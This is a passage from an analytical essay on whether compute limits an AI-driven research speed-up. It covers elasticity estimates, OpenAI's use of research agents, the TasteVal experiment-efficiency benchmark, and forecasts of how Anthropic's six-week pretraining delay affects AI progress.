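They then tried a version in which research depends on how many experiments are run at close to the size of a frontier model. That number is proportional to research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Frontier runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even as computation got cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would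 mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between these, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, as they acknowledge. One third is probably far too low if "training" means final runs, since Epoch's estimate for OpenAI implies that research used about nine times as much compute as those runs. A constant error wouldn't change the estimate of σ, but a ratio that rose or fell over the decade would.

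The higher estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. The new figure isn't clearly different from 1, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling.

If raw compute sets the pace of research, ten sites with 1,000 chips each are about as useful as one site with 10,000. If only near-frontier experiments matter, research slows unless the laboratory has clusters large enough to run them. Scaling ladders suggest that small runs can answer many questions about pretraining, while research on long agent tasks usually has to start from a strong model.

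People who expect a software explosion argue that good researchers can get more from their compute by choosing experiments carefully, running them at a smaller scale and stopping the bad ones early. Tom Davidson of Forethought has also argued that a compute bottleneck may appear only late in the process, which is possible if σ is close to one.

Sceptics reply that ideas eventually need large tests. Whitfill and Wu argue that more efficient algorithms don't solve this, because they improve the frontier run as much as the experiments. If an experiment has to be a tenth the size of the frontier run to be informative, it still needs a tenth of the frontier run's compute after both become more efficient. The sceptics' argument would weaken if AI systems became better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, an ability that Whitfill and Wu hold constant.

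### AI researchers at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, although OpenAI's compute had also grown. OpenAI believes that agents are speeding up its research but doesn't expect progress to rise as fast as these figures. It also says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

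If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, research labour would have roughly quadrupled. That assumption overstates the agents' contribution, since people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. With equal weights and no extra compute, quadrupling labour raises research effort 1.6 times if σ is 0.5 and 2.3 times if it is 2.58. Nobody measures research output well enough to distinguish between these two increases, so OpenAI's experience so far is consistent with either side of the dispute.

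The difference should become easier to see if AI labour keeps growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Choosing better experiments

AI systems may also ease a shortage of compute by wasting less of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight research tasks, including choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The AI under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on one H100 and reports the result, and the AI decides what to try next. It can use up to 40 H100-hours. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, with the same coding agent, and their best attempt became the baseline.

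Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model that is twice as efficient reaches the same score in half the GPU time. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

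More efficient experiments help most when compute is the bottleneck. With σ = 0.5, ten times as much labour multiplies research effort by 1.8. If each chip-hour also yields 2.3 times as much experimental work, effort is multiplied by 3.7, and the most that adding labour alone could multiply it by rises from 2 to 4.6.

Frontier research is much messier than these tasks. Each task fits on one chip and has a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, and the AI doesn't have to choose the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found that none contained a component new to the literature. Most combined or tuned known methods, as the human experts' submissions did.

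The quality of the final results has improved more slowly than efficiency. The best score a model reaches within its whole budget has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching good results.

These trends can still change forecasts of self-sustaining progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible bottlenecks: human labour for the parts of research that AI can't do, and compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated that as AI became more capable, its contribution to research was growing too slowly to sustain progress alone, but they left out its skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added that skill and found that progress would sustain itself under most of the plausible assumptions,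 provided that AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this result no longer holds once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

Other models don't include this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour, so its results don't show whether a shortage of experimental compute would stop the loop.

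### What laboratories with less compute achieve

Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards found that in the first half of 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which come largely from Chinese developers, trailed the best closed ones by only four months (*The Epoch Brief*, June 2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At fourfold growth a year, a lab would take about 20 months to increase its compute tenfold, so if compute alone set the pace, the lag should be far longer than four months.

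Copying the leaders' methods and outputs probably explains much of the difference. Epoch thinks training on a stronger model's output can make a developer several times as efficient, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. It took only about 4 billion tokens of text to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Copying takes time because a developer has to work out which methods matter and then do its own training run. A small academic team with little public information to work from needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model.

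The short lag shows that discoveries spread quickly, but not that the leaders could have made them with a tenth of the compute. Epoch notes that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. But DeepSeek has produced influential methods with less, such as the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The record can't fully separate the effects of compute and talent, because the richest companies also pay the most. Epoch puts salaries for early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living.

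### Time that more chips can't save

More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose answering a question takes ten two-week rounds of experiments, or 20 weeks in total. With twice as many chips, researchers could try twice as many ideas in each round and perhaps skip a few rounds, but each round would still last two weeks. This is why Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their measure applies to compute used in sequence, on one chip. It doesn't show how well an AI would use 1,000 chips at once.

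A laboratory can shorten a pretraining run by giving it more chips, up to the critical batch size. Reinforcement learning is harder to speed up because a model generates tokens one after another. If each rollout takes 100 minutes and every update waits for fresh rollouts, 500 updates take 35 days, however many chips the laboratory has. If the trainer makes four updates in the time one rollout takes, the run takes about nine days, but the model learns from older rollouts. To shorten the run further, the laboratory needs faster chips or shorter rollouts.

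Faster researchers don't shorten the run either. If a project alternates between a three-week run and a week of design and analysis, researchers who work ten times as fast cut the cycle from 28 days to about 22. AI researchers can start other projects while they wait, so the laboratory answers more questions, though it doesn't answer any one of them much sooner. Better judgement can help more, because it can reduce the number of runs a project needs.

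Extra sites mostly let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time. This suits a broad search through many ideas, such as a comparison of hundreds of data recipes. When everyone is waiting for one long run to finish, a laboratory gains more from a large cluster with a fast network.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic wanted time to make the model's weights more secure and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees out of pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining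 to January*. Smaller-scale research continued.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as considering six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

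The small figure depends on research continuing during the delay. Staff and existing AI models keep improving the methods, so the run starts in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The company will also have more chips. If its computing power grows fourfold a year, it gains about 17% in six weeks. A run planned for 100 days could then finish in about 85, which would recover 15 of the 42 lost days.

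The chips reserved for the run don't have to sit idle either. In a similar case in August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of security concerns. The number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. These figures don't measure whether that work was as valuable as the work it replaced.

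In the same model, delays in using new AI systems for research matter more than a single pause in pretraining. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays add up because each wait slows work on the next model. They still total months at most, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

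The estimate for the pretraining delay could be too low, because Anthropic could lose most of the six weeks if later work depends on the new model. Post-training can't begin without a pretrained model, and some experiments may only work on a stronger base. Pretraining has also become more important lately. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so in how well models predict text, based on a graph that OpenAI published.

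Moving 100 researchers is a separate loss, which a model of a delayed run may not include. This loss matters most if laboratories are short of labour, and less if agents can take over much of the work. Some of the researchers could also return to their old teams with better tools for monitoring large runs.

The model is also sensitive to its assumptions about how quickly AI speeds up research. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which presents a recent version, assumes that the speed-up beyond normal human pace doubles every five months. This assumption is based partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much faster AI made their coding. Their estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The forecasters suspect that employees overestimate the speed-up, and they chose a slower rate than the surveys suggest. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into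 the model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. If AI improves research more slowly than the forecasters assume, progress will depend more on large training runs, and delaying one will set progress back further.

Competition could reduce the effect to less than two or three days. If another company reaches dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay changes which company develops them but may not postpone their arrival.
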